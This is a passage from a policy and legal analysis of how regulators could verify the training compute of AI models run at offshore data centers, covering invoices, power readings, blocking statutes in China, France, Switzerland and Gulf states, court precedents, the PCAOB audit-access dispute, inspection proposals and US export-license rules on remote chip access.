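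Shell companies and resellers can hide who used the chips even when the invoice states the chip-hours accurately. According to Heim and colleagues, customers can falsify much of the identity information they give. Payment sources and the network addresses used to log in are more likely to lead to the real user. When a customer buys through a reseller, the operator's invoice names only the reseller, so the verifier needs the reseller's invoice to that customer.

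Developers also pay for chips they don't use. A company might reserve 10,000 chips for sixty days and leave them idle for half that time while its engineers fix a problem. An honest report of its compute use would then look too low compared with its invoices. A dishonest developer could falsely claim that its chips had been idle. Rack-level power readings should reveal whether they were, because idle servers draw far less power than servers in training. Chip-activity logs would also reveal this, if the operator collected them itself.

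The home-country route fails when a local operator has no foreign parent. It also fails for DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, the Singaporean operators in Johor, if the verifier is American or European. The verifier can still ask the developer for its copies of the invoices and the chip seller for its delivery records. These records would show how many chips reached the site and how long the developer rented them, but the power and activity logs would stay with the operator.

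If a cloud's parent company is Chinese, a 2017 law requires it to assist the state's intelligence work if directed, and American and European regulators have no comparable power over it. The cloud operator may also be the model's developer, as when Alibaba trains on its own cloud, so its invoices would be internal documents. In that case, the most useful outside record may be the power readings of the data center's owner. When a Chinese cloud company leases space from a Singaporean or Malaysian owner, these readings can show how many megawatts the company drew and on which days, even though the owner has never seen a job schedule.

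## When host-country law keeps the records at home

An operator that refuses to hand over its logs may cite local law. The verifier should ask which law and article, because four kinds of rule can keep records in a country, and they cover different things.

| Obstacle | Does it cover compute logs and power readings? | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking statute (forbids handing records or evidence to a foreign authority without the host government's permission) | Yes, if it covers technical or commercial information | The host government |
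| Data-export restriction (limits what may leave the country, whoever receives it) | Usually not, unless the government has listed them as important | The data regulator |
| State-secret or security classification | Only if the government has classified them, which is likelier at a state-owned or military site | The authority that classified them |
| Contractual confidentiality | Usually | The party the clause protects, often the developer |

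Privacy law is a weak excuse for withholding these records. Power readings don't identify anyone. A job schedule may include engineers' account names and network addresses, but the operator can replace those with numbers without affecting the compute calculation.

### China's rules

China has all four obstacles. Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is a blocking rule that forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving any data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Article 3 defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form", which includes telemetry and meter readings (*Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Stanford's DigiChina, 2021). The law does not name the authority that gives approval (Gibson Dunn, 2021).

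The official English text of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) sets the fine for a company at up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million (roughly €600,000) if the consequences are serious. This is much less than the €15 million or more that the Commission can impose under the AI Act. But the Chinese authorities can also suspend the company's business or revoke its license, which would worry a Chinese developer far more.

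Whether Article 36 applies depends on where the data are stored. Logs that exist only in Johor are not covered, even if the developer is Chinese, but a copy in Hangzhou is. A verifier should therefore ask for the originals in Johor.

The data-export rules are looser. Article 31 restricts the export of "important data", and the government's 2024 provisions relaxed the procedures for much other data. Open Legal Blog Archive's *China eases restrictions on cross-border data flows* (2024) summarizes Article 3 of those provisions as easing the export of data from activities such as international trade, if the data are neither personal nor important. A Chinese developer may therefore be free to send its utilization logs to a Malaysian operator to settle a bill, but need approval to send the same logs to the AI Office. Article 53 leaves state secrets to a separate law, which could cover a training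 run for the military.

Since April 2026, State Council Decree 835 has also allowed the Justice Ministry to declare a foreign investigation improper, after which nobody may carry it out or assist with it. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* describes the first two declarations, both against European Commission inquiries into foreign subsidies. The May declaration concerned Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, and the August one concerned the online retailer JD.com. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that foreigners who take part in such an investigation can have their Chinese assets frozen, and that a Chinese company harmed by the investigation can sue anyone who assisted.

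Roberts, Zhang and Ke expect the same risk when other foreign regulators seek documents in China without a genuine connection (*New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction*, 2026). In the Nuctech case, the ministry objected to demands for "broad and unnecessary information" (translated in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*). It would have less reason to object to a request for the chip-hours of one named training run than to a request for employees' mailboxes.

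### European rules

France passed its blocking statute, Law No. 68-678 of 1968, in response to foreign investigations of French companies. Article 1 bis forbids anyone to request or disclose economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, except through treaty channels. It would apply to an American regulator that wanted power readings from a data center in Lyon for an enforcement case. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company. Since 2022, companies have had to report such requests to a government office called SISSE, which gives an opinion within a month. The statute should not obstruct the AI Office, which acts under EU law.

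Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code forbids anyone on Swiss soil to perform an official act for a foreign state without permission, regardless of the type of record involved. The penalty is up to three years in prison. An American inspector who collected logs in a Zurich data center could break this law, and so could a Zurich accountant who collected them for her. A company may generally submit its own records to foreign proceedings, but submitting confidential information about customers is riskier.

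Two EU rules restrict transfers to authorities outside the Union:

- Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. A foreign order to disclose such data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although other legal grounds for the transfer may exist. It is no obstacle to power readings or anonymized job schedules.
- Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. They must prevent foreign governments from obtaining it where that would conflict with EU or national law. Without a treaty, a provider may obey a foreign order only if the foreign system requires orders to be specific and proportionate and lets a court review objections. Even then it may disclose only the minimum.

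Article 32 could therefore cover the telemetry logs from a training run on rented chips in Finland if, for example, the logs were the developer's trade secrets. A landlord that supplies only space and power is probably not a provider of "data processing services", so the article would not cover its meter readings.

### The rules where most of the offshore sites are

Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia have no general blocking statute that would cover a private operator's compute logs or power readings. Their data-export rules, like those of the two Gulf states, mainly protect personal data.

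| Host country | Main data-export rule | What else could cover the records |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Personal Data Protection Act 2010, section 129 | Official Secrets Act 1972, for classified official documents |
| Singapore | Personal Data Protection Act 2012, section 26 | Official Secrets Act 1935, for official information |
| Indonesia | Law No. 27 of 2022, Article 56 | Regulation No. 71 of 2019, which keeps public bodies' data in the country |
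| United Arab Emirates | Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, Articles 22 and 23 | Penal code of 2021, Articles 178 and 432 |
| Saudi Arabia | Personal Data Protection Law, Article 29 | The 2011 law on disclosing classified documents |

In *Offshore Embeddedness Beyond the Wall*, a study of Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia, Yang and Li (2025) call Singapore's approach to data transfers permissive and note that Indonesia aims its localization rules at finance. Neither country's rules are obviously aimed at an AI developer's job schedule.

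The Emirates come closest to having a blocking rule. Article 178 of the penal code punishes anyone who, without a permit, collects data, documents or statistics to hand to a foreign state. The literal wording could cover an engineer in Abu Dhabi who compiles power readings for the AI Office, so the operator should ask for a permit first. Article 432 punishes people who reveal secrets entrusted to them through their work, unless the owner of the secret consents.

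Saudi Arabia has no general blocking statute either. But Humain is state-owned, so the government could treat its site records as official documents more easily than it could a private landlord's.

The Malaysian operator in Johor therefore can't truthfully cite a blocking statute. Its contract with the developer is a more likely obstacle, which the developer's written consent would remove. (The Malaysian government could still pass a new law or classify official papers about the site. Under section 16A of the Official Secrets Act, no court may question the certificate that makes a document secret.)

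### How courts decide when two laws conflict

The leading American case began with a plane crash in Iowa in 1980. The injured people sued the two French state-owned companies that had built and sold the aircraft, and the companies refused to produce documents in France, relying partly on the 1968 statute. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the French law did not take away an American court's power to order production. It told judges to consider:

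- how important the records are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- whether American interests would suffer more from a refusal than the other country's would from disclosure

If the only surviving job schedules in an American export-control investigation are in Hangzhou, their importance and the lack of another source would favor production. Their foreign origin and China's interest in enforcing Article 36 would count against it. Investigators could improve their chances by asking for thirty days of records from one cluster instead of everything the company holds on AI training.

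American courts have usually ordered production. In 2010 a federal court in New York ordered Air France to hand over documents in an antitrust case despite the 1968 French statute. In 2018 an Arizona court instead required the parties to use the treaty procedure that France accepts. Courts have also ordered production over Chinese objections. In *Richmark* (1992), an appeals court upheld fines of $10,000 a day against a Chinese company that had invoked state secrecy. In *Philips v. Buan* (2022), an Illinois court ordered production over an objection based on the Data Security Law.

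One reason for these rulings is that people are rarely punished for complying with a foreign order. The only well-known conviction under the French statute dates from 2007, when France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer. He had used a false story to try to get information from a former insurance executive for an American lawsuit, so he was not punished for obeying a court order. Punishment is a more realistic threat under the Swiss rule. In 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had given client files to the US Justice Department. China's Decree 835 is too new to judge by its record, and CMS found that the ministry had not yet issued a prohibition order under it against any named company.

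EU law makes less allowance for conflicting foreign law than the American test does. After the Commission inspected Nuctech's Dutch and Polish offices in April 2024, the company refused access to employees' emails stored in China. It cited Articles 31 and 36 of the Data Security Law, among other provisions, according to JD Supra's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*. The president of the EU's General Court declined to suspend the Commission's request. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) reports that he found the company had not proved that Chinese law prohibited access. Mei (2026), in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, argues that EU law has no defense for a company whose own government forbids it to comply. The Commission can then fine the company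 or draw conclusions from its refusal.

This was only an interim ruling, and Skadden notes that it leaves open whether a European subsidiary must fetch data from its foreign parent when it has no technical access to that data. The General Court heard the main case in April 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*. The interim ruling concerned companies that the Commission was investigating, so it would not help the AI Office compel an unrelated operator in Johor.

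### Data embassies

A host country can also agree to let another country's law apply in its territory. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes a data embassy as a data center in one country that is legally controlled from outside it, usually by a foreign state. Estonia and Luxembourg created the first in 2017, and Estonia uses it to store copies of government data.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for comment in April 2025, would extend the idea to commercial computing. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that the data embassies would host a foreign entity's data, applications and infrastructure under foreign law. The draft provides for three types of site:

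- Private hubs, which only the guest country operates, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025).
- Extended hubs, which a company operates under the guest country's law and an agreement between the two governments.
- Virtual hubs, where a Saudi-based provider hosts customers' content under the law of a chosen foreign state.

Suppose the United States became the guest country at a hub near Riyadh and an American developer trained a model there. An American verifier with a legal right to the logs could demand them as if the data center were in Texas, but the arrangement would probably close the site to verifiers from elsewhere. The AI Office would have to ask Washington to order disclosure, because Saudi Arabia would have given up the authority to do so. If Washington wanted to protect the developer, the records would be harder to obtain than at an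 ordinary Saudi data center.

A virtual hub's promise of foreign law concerns customers' content, so it might not cover the operator's own records, such as power readings and job schedules. The hub agreement would need to specify who can demand those records. The Saudi electricity supplier would keep its meter readings in any case.

The proposal may never become law in this form. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, a contractor's blog post from around the turn of 2026, found no published final text and called the role of Saudi courts in extended hubs an open question. In July 2026, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* listed new Saudi AI policies and consultations, but not the hub law.

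### What to try when the records cannot leave

The verifier should first ask the operator and developer to preserve the records, since this doesn't require exporting them. The Commission did this in the Nuctech case when it requested a legal hold on the mailboxes (Squire Patton Boggs, *Court order highlights the European Commission’s extensive dawn raid powers*, 2024). She can then try the following options in order, from the least intrusive to the last resort.

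#### Ask for non-personal totals

The operator could send only the number and model of chips, the start and end dates, the chip-hours and the energy used. At 13 megawatts, the 10,000 chips in Johor would use about 9,400 megawatt-hours in thirty days and 18,700 in sixty, so the energy figure alone could reveal a hidden second month. A blocking statute may still cover these figures, but the host government can approve their release more easily than the release of a month of raw logs.

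The verifier can no longer check the sums, look for gaps or recalculate utilization. It could not tell 31% utilization from 39% using chip-hours and energy, so the Johor question would remain unresolved.

#### Seek the host government's permission

If totals are not enough, the operator or developer should apply to the authority that can approve disclosure. The applicant should name the run, the records and the dates, and offer to remove other customers' data. Where no law requires permission, as seems to be the case in Johor, a letter from the host government confirming this may be enough to reassure the operator.

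Applying for permission to release the records takes time and alerts the host government to the investigation. If the government wants to protect the developer, it may warn the developer or approve the release of only harmless records. Without a preservation request, the detailed telemetry may be gone before permission arrives. A written refusal is still useful because it shows that the legal obstacle is real.

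#### Review the records inside the country

If the host country consents, the verifier's experts could read the raw logs at the operator's office and take home only their findings. This would give them better evidence than totals, because they could compare job schedules with power readings day by day. But they would have to work on machines the operator provides, and if someone later disputed the result, they would have no copy to reanalyze.

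Viewing the records by video link from Brussels may not avoid the export rules. Irish regulators treated Chinese employees' remote access to TikTok's European data as a transfer under the GDPR. Mondaq's *Verify, Guarantee, Demonstrate* reports that in June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the finding that the transfers broke the rules. That case involved personal data, but other countries may define a transfer just as broadly.

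A dispute over a Chinese AI company's source code shows the risk of rejecting a local review. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, relies mainly on the company's lawyers for its account. In 2020 the company settled a copying claim by an American competitor and agreed to send its code to an outside reviewer. China then restricted exports of the technology and refused an export permit, so the company offered to let the reviewer inspect the code in China. An arbitrator in New York rejected the offer and awarded the competitor $70 million. In October 2026 a Chinese court refused to enforce the award on public-policy grounds. Even if the account is one-sided, the competitor got neither the agreed review nor, in China, the money, so a verifier who receives a similar offer should usually accept it.

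#### Use a local auditor

If the host will not admit foreign officials, a local accounting or engineering firm may be able to check the records. The verifier should specify the checks in advance and choose the firm, or at least be able to reject it. The firm could compare the chip-hours with the invoices and meter readings, then report the totals and any gaps.

A verifier that relies on a local auditor does not examine the evidence directly. The auditor also depends on the host government for its license, and its work has to be checked from abroad, which was the problem at issue in the long US-Chinese dispute over audit inspections. The Swiss and Emirati blocking provisions could still apply to a local auditor. In China, Decree 834 restricts some supply-chain investigations, according to RegFollower, and might cover an auditor tracing where the chips came from.

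#### Draw an adverse inference

If all other methods fail, the verifier can conclude that the missing records would have hurt the party that withheld them. She should limit that conclusion to what the other evidence shows was possible. In Johor, an unjustified refusal could support treating the model as above the EU threshold, which the chips could have passed in thirty days at normal utilization. It could not support a finding that training used 10^26 FLOP, because the chips could not have performed that much computation even at full speed.

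A refusal to release records also has to be judged by who refused. A developer that won't consent to the release of its own billing records invites suspicion, but if it consents and an independent operator still refuses, that is weak evidence against the developer. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the US Supreme Court held that a judge should not dismiss a company's case when Swiss law had prevented it from producing records despite good-faith efforts, but it allowed the judge to draw unfavorable inferences about particular facts.

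The AI Act has no rule that treats a refusal to provide records as proof of training compute, so the Commission would have to defend in court any inference it drew from one. It could argue that the developer chose where to train and could have secured access to the logs in its contract. That argument is persuasive if the blocking law already existed when the developer signed, but much less so if the host country passed it halfway through the run. The verifier would still have no measured total and should revise the inference if the records become available.

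## Arranging access with the host government

Malaysia has no blocking statute that covers the Johor logs, but the AI Office still needs a way to get them. States usually obtain records from private buildings abroad by asking the host government. They have channels for such requests in criminal justice and financial supervision, but none for training compute.

### The existing channels

A mutual legal assistance treaty commits two states to gathering evidence for each other's criminal cases. The requesting state writes to a central authority in the other state, which checks the request and gets a local prosecutor or court to order the data center operator to produce the records. The United States has had such a treaty with Malaysia since 2009, so an American prosecutor investigating a willful export-control violation could use it to seek job schedules and meter readings from a data center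 in Johor.

The AI Office can't use this channel, because breaches of the AI Act lead to administrative fines, not prosecution. Even prosecutors can be refused, since many treaties let a state decline a request if the conduct would be lawful on its own territory, and misstating compute to a foreign regulator may well not be a crime in Malaysia. The process is also slow. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. An operator would probably delete its detailed chip logs within that time.

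Regulators can also cooperate directly under a memorandum of understanding. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) runs the largest such scheme, for securities regulators. IOSCO says that under its basic memorandum, regulators exchange ownership information and transaction records, and no signatory may let bank-secrecy law block the exchange. A 2017 enhanced version adds audit working papers, telephone and internet records, and compelled interviews, according to SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page by Hong Kong's regulator. Malaysia signed that version on May 14, 2025, according to The Star's *SC signs IOSCO EMMoU to strengthen market integrity, safeguard investor interests* (2025). Kenya and Spain joined at the same time, and Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* counts 27 earlier signatories. The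 basic memorandum has many more members, and Mondo Visione (2026) names Belize as the latest.

The IOSCO agreements would help with the Johor run only if it became a securities case, for instance because a listed developer had misled investors about its training. They are more useful as a template for an agreement on compute. Before signing, a regulator has to show that its own law lets it obtain and share the records, so countries have to fix gaps in their law first. IOSCO also resolved to put pressure on members that have not signed by gradually restricting their influence on key decisions, since they may offer wrongdoers a safe haven, according to CMS's *IOSCO* (2013). Such an agreement would need a Malaysian agency with the power to demand meter readings from the operator.

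The channel most closely related to AI is the network of national AI institutes. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). They work on methods for testing models and have no joint power to inspect anything. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Gulf states are not members, but Singapore is, so the EU's AI Office can at least ask a counterpart in the Johor developer's home country for help.

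### How American inspectors got to read Chinese audit papers

The nearest precedent for opening the Johor records comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress established in 2002, inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors abroad. China kept its auditors' working papers closed, arguing that they could contain state secrets. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB designates China and Hong Kong unavailable for audit investigations*, the board had never completed a full inspection of a mainland firm, and the authorities had often interfered. A 2013 memorandum on enforcement cooperation did little to change this.

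In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin disclosed that it had invented about $300 million in sales, and that December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act requires the board to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents complete inspections. If it does, companies that use the affected auditors must disclose this in their annual reports, and if the obstruction continues, the Securities and Exchange Commission must ban trading in their shares (Federal Register). The ban originally applied after three consecutive years. On December 16, 2021, the board determined that authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing complete inspections (PCAOB (2021)), which put hundreds of Chinese companies at risk of delisting.

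In August 2022, China signed an agreement that gave the American audit board sole discretion over which firms and audits to inspect. The board could also see the complete papers, keep information it needed, and interview staff directly. China's securities regulator added that the Americans would receive the papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. Two weeks earlier, PetroChina, China Life and three other state-owned companies had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China may therefore have removed some of its most sensitive files from the board's reach before giving it access to the rest.

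From September to November 2022, more than thirty of the board's staff worked in Hong Kong, inspecting KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The board had chosen both firms without consulting Beijing (TMTPost). On December 15 it declared that it had complete access and withdrew its 2021 finding. Its chair warned that this was not a "clean bill of health" for the firms (Caproasia). The first inspection reports, published in May 2023, supported her warning. In seven of the eight audits examined, including all four by KPMG Huazhen, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. That November the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a combined $7.9 million (PCAOB, *All International Updates*).

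The threat of a trading ban remains in force. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two, and the board has to keep judging whether its access is complete. The board had not reinstated its finding against China by the end of 2024.

The 2013 memorandum and the 2022 agreement covered much of the same ground, but only the later one was backed by a deadline and a sanction. The sanction put pressure on Beijing because it fell on hundreds of companies at once. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* quotes the PCAOB as saying that access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". Because inspectors could choose the files freely, China could not offer only its tidiest audits. Meeting in Hong Kong probably helped too, since the papers stayed on Chinese territory and the inspectors stayed out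 of mainland offices. *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) complains that basic compliance took more than 15 years and an act of Congress.

Much of this could work for compute, since job schedules and meter readings are documents too, and the AI Office could read them in Singapore if Malaysia did not want EU officials in Johor. The leverage is harder to copy, because Chinese audit firms had registered with the American board, which obliged them to cooperate, while the Johor operator has no tie to the EU. The EU could create one by accepting models only from data centers whose operators had agreed to inspection. A ban on one developer with €10 million of European sales would hardly trouble the Malaysian government, but a ban on every model trained in Malaysia might. The wider ban would also hurt honest developers who had no say in Malaysian policy.

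### Inspecting a data center without taking its secrets

Audit inspectors read complete files and kept what they needed. An AI developer would resist that because its files contain the model itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six "layers" of verification meant to work even when governments try to hide violations. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, and using several together would make cheating harder.

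| Layer | What it could show about the Johor run | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed certificates of the code and data the chips ran | Limited versions exist, but probably with flaws an attacker could use |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared run | Devices and analysis still to be developed |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Methods incomplete |
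| Whistleblower programs | An unreported second month or falsified logs | Usable now, but effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between engineers' accounts | Usable now, but effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites or runs | In use, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

The verification layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529 contributors, and it would be difficult to keep all of them quiet about a false compute total, though a small developer near the EU threshold has fewer people to keep quiet.

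#### Joint teams and sealed equipment

Baker and colleagues propose that the host's representatives accompany inspectors throughout their visits, as in arms control. If the host distrusts the verifier's citizens, a national office could also hire interviewers from third countries. The host may distrust monitoring devices too, since a power sensor might contain a hidden transmitter. Both sides would therefore agree on a simple, open design, scan the devices, take some apart and keep them off the internet. Tamper-evident enclosures would reassure the verifier that nobody had altered the devices afterwards.

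Other proposals differ mainly in how much access they demand:

- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have both sides watch the entrances, so that nobody could move chips in or out unnoticed, and rates this as feasible in under two years. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds challenge inspections, modeled on the chemical weapons regime, in which a state can request a surprise visit to a suspect site.
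- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls for continuous verification on site. If the methods proved inadequate, the chips would have to be switched off.

Industry opposition can stop such plans. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concludes from this that inspectors should visit only the largest clusters.

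#### Confirming a total without seeing the model

The most promising idea for checking a compute report is to repeat small parts of the training. Suppose the Johor developer declares 1.67 million steps of 8 million tokens each for a model with 100 billion parameters. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model and gives the verifier a hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the snapshot. After the run, the verifier picks some steps at random. The developer loads the relevant snapshots and data into a "trusted cluster", which repeats the steps and checks that they lead to the next snapshot.

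The verifier would supply and guard the machines in this cluster so the developer could not rig the result. The developer's side would control the room and everything that leaves it. One step takes about 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, so 64 H100s at 40% utilization could repeat 100 steps in roughly five hours. If the samples match, the verifier multiplies the compute per step by the number of steps to get 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and leaves with that total and a passing result.

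The first snapshot should contain random numbers, because otherwise the developer could have started from a model it had already trained in secret. The last snapshot should match the model on sale. A dishonest developer might still forge a shorter chain of snapshots leading to the same model, and Baker and colleagues list testing for such forgeries as an unsolved problem. The method also misses synthetic data that the developer generated and threw away.

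Sensors could fill that gap by showing whether the chips did more than the declared work. Signs of extra work would include a run that seems needlessly slow or machines that draw more power than the run requires. But the estimates are imprecise, and Baker and colleagues recommend this approach where large margins of error are acceptable. The Johor run is too close to the EU threshold to allow such margins.

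#### What exists so far

The best test to date evaluated a model but did not measure its compute. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected shared code and ran it on private data without revealing the data to each other (Lawfare). *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that signs records of training, but so far only for classification and regression on images and tables. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets a customer pick parts of a fine-tuning run and check them against recorded hashes. That system is close to what a verifier needs, though pretraining a large model is a much bigger job than fine-tuning one.

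Network taps are less advanced. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a device that would record a hash of everything entering or leaving a data center, so that an auditor could later demand the matching data. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Cankaya's workshop report, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes participants as still deciding on plans for small demonstrations. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* outlines a plan by a vendor, Lucid Computing, for trials on a working cluster in which an independent team would try to defeat the equipment. The company promises to publish failures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, there is no prototype of the most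 ambitious idea, which would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements. But to check the Johor run today, a verifier would have to rely on escorted visits, interviews and copies of the logs.

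### Embedded evaluators and the US-China channel

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator working inside a developer might see its training files and its copies of telemetry from any country. But a developer cannot grant access to a data center that someone else owns. If the companies let evaluators look at foreign sites at all, the pledges would help most at sites such as Stargate UAE, where OpenAI is to be one of the operators. They would not help with a developer in Singapore that has made no such pledge.

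Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions inspections or compute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

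Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent's account of the meeting did not mention access to data centers. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

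The United States and China could use the channel to warn each other about a dangerous model trained in Johor, but they would not have to disclose the model's training compute, and Malaysia is not a party to it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Such rules might eventually give each government better records to share. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

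### What the host government might want in return

Malaysia has little reason to open the Johor data center just because Brussels asks. Data centers bring investment, and tenants may move to Indonesia or Thailand if inspectors ask for their logs. The records could also reveal details of the power supply or of other customers' business. Malaysia also may not want to treat Chinese tenants more harshly than American ones. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's ministries objected to the American remote-access rule in November. The ministries could also object to a Malaysian agreement that seemed to target Chinese companies.

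An agreement would be easier to accept if it applied to every cluster above a certain size, whoever rents it. In exchange for access, Malaysia could reasonably ask for:

- its own officials on every inspection team, and a copy of the findings
- a promise that the AI Office will use the records only to check compute, and will not pass them to tax or export-control authorities
- training for its engineers and support for joining the network of AI institutes
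- the same access to data centers in Europe when a model trained there is sold in Malaysia

A promise to use the records only for checking compute would also matter to the operator, because its logs could otherwise be used in an American export-control case. But the promise would make the agreement less attractive to the US government, whose cooperation the EU might want at other sites.

The request for equal access would cause Brussels the most trouble. When investigating a model, the AI Office has no express power to enter a data center, even in Finland, so it could not offer Malaysian inspectors a visit there without the operator's consent or a change in the law.

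## Export-license conditions as a source of information

The EU has little to offer Malaysia in return for access to the Johor data center, and it has no leverage over the operator. The United States has leverage over both Malaysia and the operator, because Nvidia's chips depend on American technology and the US government regulates them even after a foreign buyer has installed them. Suppliers of nuclear material have long retained similar rights over how their customers use it.

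The legal basis for license conditions is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, enforces. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the regulations apply to advanced chips from anywhere in the world that have a sufficient American connection. A company may need a license to export such a chip from the United States, to reexport it from one foreign country to another, or to make a "transfer (in-country)", which includes a change in the chip's use. An operator in Johor can therefore need American permission to use machines it already owns for a new purpose. BIS can attach conditions to a license, such as regular reports, and can cut off an operator's supply of chips.

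### The limit of 12 million TPP

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the American rule of November 2026, applies this authority to rented computing. It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while BIS still accepts comments. WilmerHale says BIS issued the rule on November 15, but most other law firms say November 16. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the comment period ends on January 18, 2027, while National Law Review (2026) says January 19, perhaps because the 18th is a federal holiday.

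Under the new section 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips or servers needs a license if they know the items will go to a data center that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of the 22 countries of Country Group D:5, which includes China. BIS decides each application case by case.

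TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the operation. For 16-bit training, the limit converts as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.35 ≈ 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second at 35% utilization

10^25 FLOP ÷ 2.6 × 10^17 ≈ 38 million seconds, or about 440 days

At that rate, a customer just below the limit would need about 12 years to reach the threshold in the American state laws. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates how many chips it takes to exceed the limit.

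| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

TPP is an imperfect guide to training speed. The B300's high TPP appears to come from its speed on 4-bit numbers, but at 16 bits it is about as fast as a B200. A customer with 223 B300s would therefore need about 660 days to reach 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit training.

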